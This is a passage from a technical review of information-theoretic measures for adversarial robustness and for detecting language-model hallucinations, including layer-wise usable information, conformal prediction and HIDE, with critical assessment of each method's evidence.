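The estimates still reflected robustness across several CIFAR-10 networks: those with lower estimated vulnerability lost less accuracy when images were attacked. Networks trained to resist attacks kept about 50 per cent accuracy under attack, with calculated limits of about 75 per cent. Ordinary networks fell to almost zero, with limits of about 30 per cent.

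The resistant networks also had higher estimates of I(X;T) on normal images, up to 2.5 bits compared with 1.8. A high estimate is therefore a good sign for a network here, even though a high rate is a warning sign for an individual input. Zhu and colleagues trained representations without labels to keep as much information as possible under attack, then trained attack-resistant classifiers on top of them. The classifiers reached 31.5 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 15.1 per cent when the representations were trained to keep information about normal images only.

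Other researchers had claimed the opposite, that a bottleneck protects a network by discarding the details that attackers exploit. Korshunova and colleagues (2021) re-examined this claim with a wider range of attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* and found that a bottleneck alone is not a strong defence. They think gradient obfuscation probably influenced the earlier results. Many attacks follow the gradient of the network's error to find a harmful change to the input, and if the gradient is uninformative, the attack fails even though harmful changes exist.

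### How much a context helps to predict the question

Language models often hallucinate, giving fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the supplied text. In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) looked for a warning sign of hallucination when a passage does not answer the question. Their score, layer-wise usable information, measures how much the passage reduces the model's uncertainty about the words of the question.

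The method passes each layer's representation directly to the model's final output step, which normally receives only the last layer's, and records the probability of each token of the question with and without the passage. If a token has probability 1/16 without the passage and 1/2 with it, the uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 1, so the layer gains 3 bits. If adding the passage lowers the token's probability from 1/2 to 1/8 in another layer, that layer loses 2 bits. The score averages these changes over the question's tokens and adds them across layers, which gives 1 bit for this one token and two layers.

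Usable information, as defined earlier, is what the best decoder in a class can extract, so it cannot be negative if the decoder is free to ignore the passage. Kim and colleagues instead use one fixed decoder, and without an instruction in the prompt, their average scores on one dataset were between −4 and −5. Part of the score may therefore reflect how poorly the final output step decodes layers it was not trained on.

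The score also measures how predictable the question is, not whether the passage answers it. A story about a fish called Asta makes the question "How old was Asta?" much easier to predict, even if the story never mentions an age. The calculation uses only the passage and the question, so the score is the same whether the model then answers correctly or not.

Kim and colleagues report that layer-wise information separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than every alternative they tested, on three datasets and with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The alternatives included the entropy of the output, the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of many sampled answers differ. Layer-wise information required at most 1.16 times the computation of a single pass through the model, compared with about 100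 times for semantic entropy.

The results look weaker when averaged for individual prompts. With the instruction "Is this question answerable?", 100 examples from one dataset averaged 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. With "Do you like your answer?", the averages were 0.161 for answerable questions and −0.023 for unanswerable ones. The wording of the instruction can affect the score more than whether the question has an answer. In one example, an answerable question scored −6.8 without an instruction, while an unanswerable one scored −0.4 with a yes-or-no instruction. A threshold would therefore have to be specific to the prompt.

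Kim and colleagues compared their score with methods that use a single layer, to show that all the layers are needed. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their score classified 56 per cent of cases correctly without an instruction, compared with 55 per cent for a last-layer method and 17 per cent for a first-layer method. If the task is a yes-or-no decision, reversing the first-layer method's answers would make 83 per cent of them correct. That suggests a fault in the baseline, and the comparison is weak evidence for adding up the layers.

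### Answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction avoids having to choose a threshold by hand. Instead of one answer, it returns a set of answers that contains a correct one with a chosen probability. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, combined it with layer-wise information in four steps:

1. Sample between 10 and 50 answers to each of N questions whose correct answers are known.
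2. Give every distinct answer a reliability score between 0 and 1, and record 1 minus the score of the best correct answer. If no sampled answer is correct, record infinity.
3. Sort the N recorded values and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the acceptable error rate.
4. For a new question, return every sampled answer for which 1 minus the score is at or below the threshold.

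With nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest value. If the threshold is 0.4, the set includes every answer with a reliability of at least 0.6.

The guarantee holds for any scoring rule, even a useless one, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, but a better score gives smaller sets. Wang and colleagues' score gives equal weight to the share of samples that gave the answer and to layer-wise information. They apply layer-wise information to the answer instead of the question, measuring how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about each sampled answer.

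They evaluated the method on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with calibration questions from one subject and test questions from another. Averaged over five models, the method's answer sets omitted the correct answer 11.9 per cent of the time and contained 1.80 answers, compared with 14.4 per cent and 2.17 answers for an earlier conformal method. The improvement was smaller on medical questions when the calibration and test questions came from the same source. For example, in one model the average set shrank from 1.70 answers to 1.63.

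These results suggest that the combined score transfers between subjects better than the earlier one. They don't show how much layer-wise information contributes, because Wang and colleagues report no test of either half of the score alone. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer applies when the subjects differ.

The method's scaling removes the absolute size of the layer-wise values, which a warning would need. For each question, it rescales these values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest nearly 1. Two answers with values of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore get almost the same scores as two with values of 5 and 10. The method can rank the answers to one question, but this half of the score cannot show that the model has little support for any of them.

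### Dependence between the prompt and the answer

In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) expected an answer's representations to depend less on those of the prompt when the answer is hallucinated. Their method, HIDE, selects up to 20 keywords from the prompt and the same number from the answer, and takes their representations from a middle layer. For each group, it builds a matrix of similarities like the one used in the Rényi entropy estimates. It then compares the two matrices with a version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a standard test for dependence, and a low score suggests that the answer is hallucinated.

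On four question-answering datasets, HIDE's average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.74 for each of six models. Chatterjee and colleagues report an average improvement of about 29 per cent over the best method that needs only one answer, and about 3 per cent over the best method that compares several answers. HIDE took roughly half as long as the multi-answer methods.

Results varied a lot between models. On trivia questions in Llama 3 8B, HIDE reached 0.66, against 0.81 for a method that compares the hidden states of five answers. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, a simple score based on the raw outputs averaged 0.77, ahead of HIDE's 0.73. The same score averaged 0.37 in Llama 3 8B, where it ranked errors below correct answers more often than above, so output signals can also fail to transfer between models.

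HIDE probably does not measure dependence. The standard test needs matched pairs, such as the height and weight of the same person. HIDE picks keywords from the prompt and the answer separately, so nothing links the first keyword from the prompt to the first from the answer.

Chatterjee and colleagues also changed the formula so that it would work for very short answers. If all the similarities are close to 1, the new formula gives approximately

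(n − 1) / n²,

where n is the number of keywords, whatever the text says. That is 0.25 for two keywords, 0.12 for seven and 0.05 for twenty. Their own comparison suggests that the similarities were indeed close to 1. In Llama 3 8B, a standard version of the formula never gave more than about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, as we would expect if the matrices were almost constant, while HIDE's scores ranged from 0 to 0.25.

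HIDE may therefore mainly detect long answers. This would explain why the choice of layer made almost no difference. Using the average best threshold, 0.12, would then amount to flagging any answer with more than seven keywords. Length could predict errors on these datasets because an answer counted as correct only if it closely resembled a reference answer. Reference answers are often short, so a right answer inside a long sentence could count as a hallucination. The comparison did not include answer length as a baseline, although it would require the least computation of all.

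The best threshold varied from 0.08 to 0.19 between models and datasets. If the formula above holds, a threshold of 0.08 flags answers with 12 or more keywords, while 0.19 flags those with four or more. One-word answers always score 0, so HIDE flagged "Greece" as a hallucination although it was correct.

### What hidden states add to the output

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much a model's hidden states, its internal representations, improve on a strong detector that uses only the output. That detector combined the answer's identity, format and text with the prompt and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added a classifier trained on the hidden states of one layer and compared the AUROC with and without it on the same test examples.

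In one task, models had to recall the official identifiers of software weaknesses and hacking techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an invented identifier. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
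| Qwen2.5 7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |

Used alone, the hidden states performed best on the recall task. Adding them to the output detector helped least on that task, because the detector's score was already close to 1 and had little room to improve. In Llama, adding them raised the score by 0.004 on recall and 0.039 on multiple choice, but it removed similar shares of the remaining ranking errors, about a seventh on recall and about a sixth on multiple choice.

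The gain also depends on how much of the output the baseline uses. Llama often explained its choices, but when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, hidden states appeared to add 0.060. Including the full response reduced this to 0.039, so about a third of the apparent gain came from evidence already in the visible text. A study that compares an internal score only with token probabilities can easily overstate the score's value.

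Hidden states may still be useful when repeated sampling would take too much computation. On multiple choice, a detector using only hidden states did slightly better than the whole output detector, which needed several answers per question. But Li and colleagues could not estimate how well the detectors would work on identifiers absent from the training data. On the recall task, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, so a detector could do well by remembering which identifiers were invented. The study also tested classifiers trained on labelled errors, and does not show what layer-wise information or HIDE would add to the same baseline.

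### Where a disturbance shows and where repair works

Even if a change in a representation predicts a failure, the layer where the change is largest may not be the right one to fix. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this by giving language models text with typing errors and similar disturbances. They measured three things for each layer:

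- Sensitivity is how far the disturbance turns the layer's average representation away from its normal direction.
- Causality is the share of failures that the model corrects when researchers put the undisturbed representation back in that layer.
- Repair is the improvement from training a small add-on, called an adapter, in a group of neighbouring layers.

In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, the two models where restoring representations worked reliably, restoration generally helped least in the layers whose representations had shifted most. The rank correlations were between −0.72 and −0.88. However, neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

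Restoration helped most in early layers, but adapters also did the most harm there. In Qwen2.5 7B, an adapter in layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 7.8 percentage points. Labiosa and colleagues traced the damage to the layers that follow, because an early adapter changes the input to all of them, even when the text contains no errors, and so disrupts processing that worked before. Adapters were safest in the deepest layers, although the improvements over having no adapter were small.

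Sensitivity was also a poor guide to which model would fail. Three new kinds of typing error moved the final representation about five times as far in Llama 3 8B as in Phi-3.5, but Llama still solved 87 to 90 per cent of the problems it had solved without the errors, while Phi solved 60 to 72 per cent of those it had solved.
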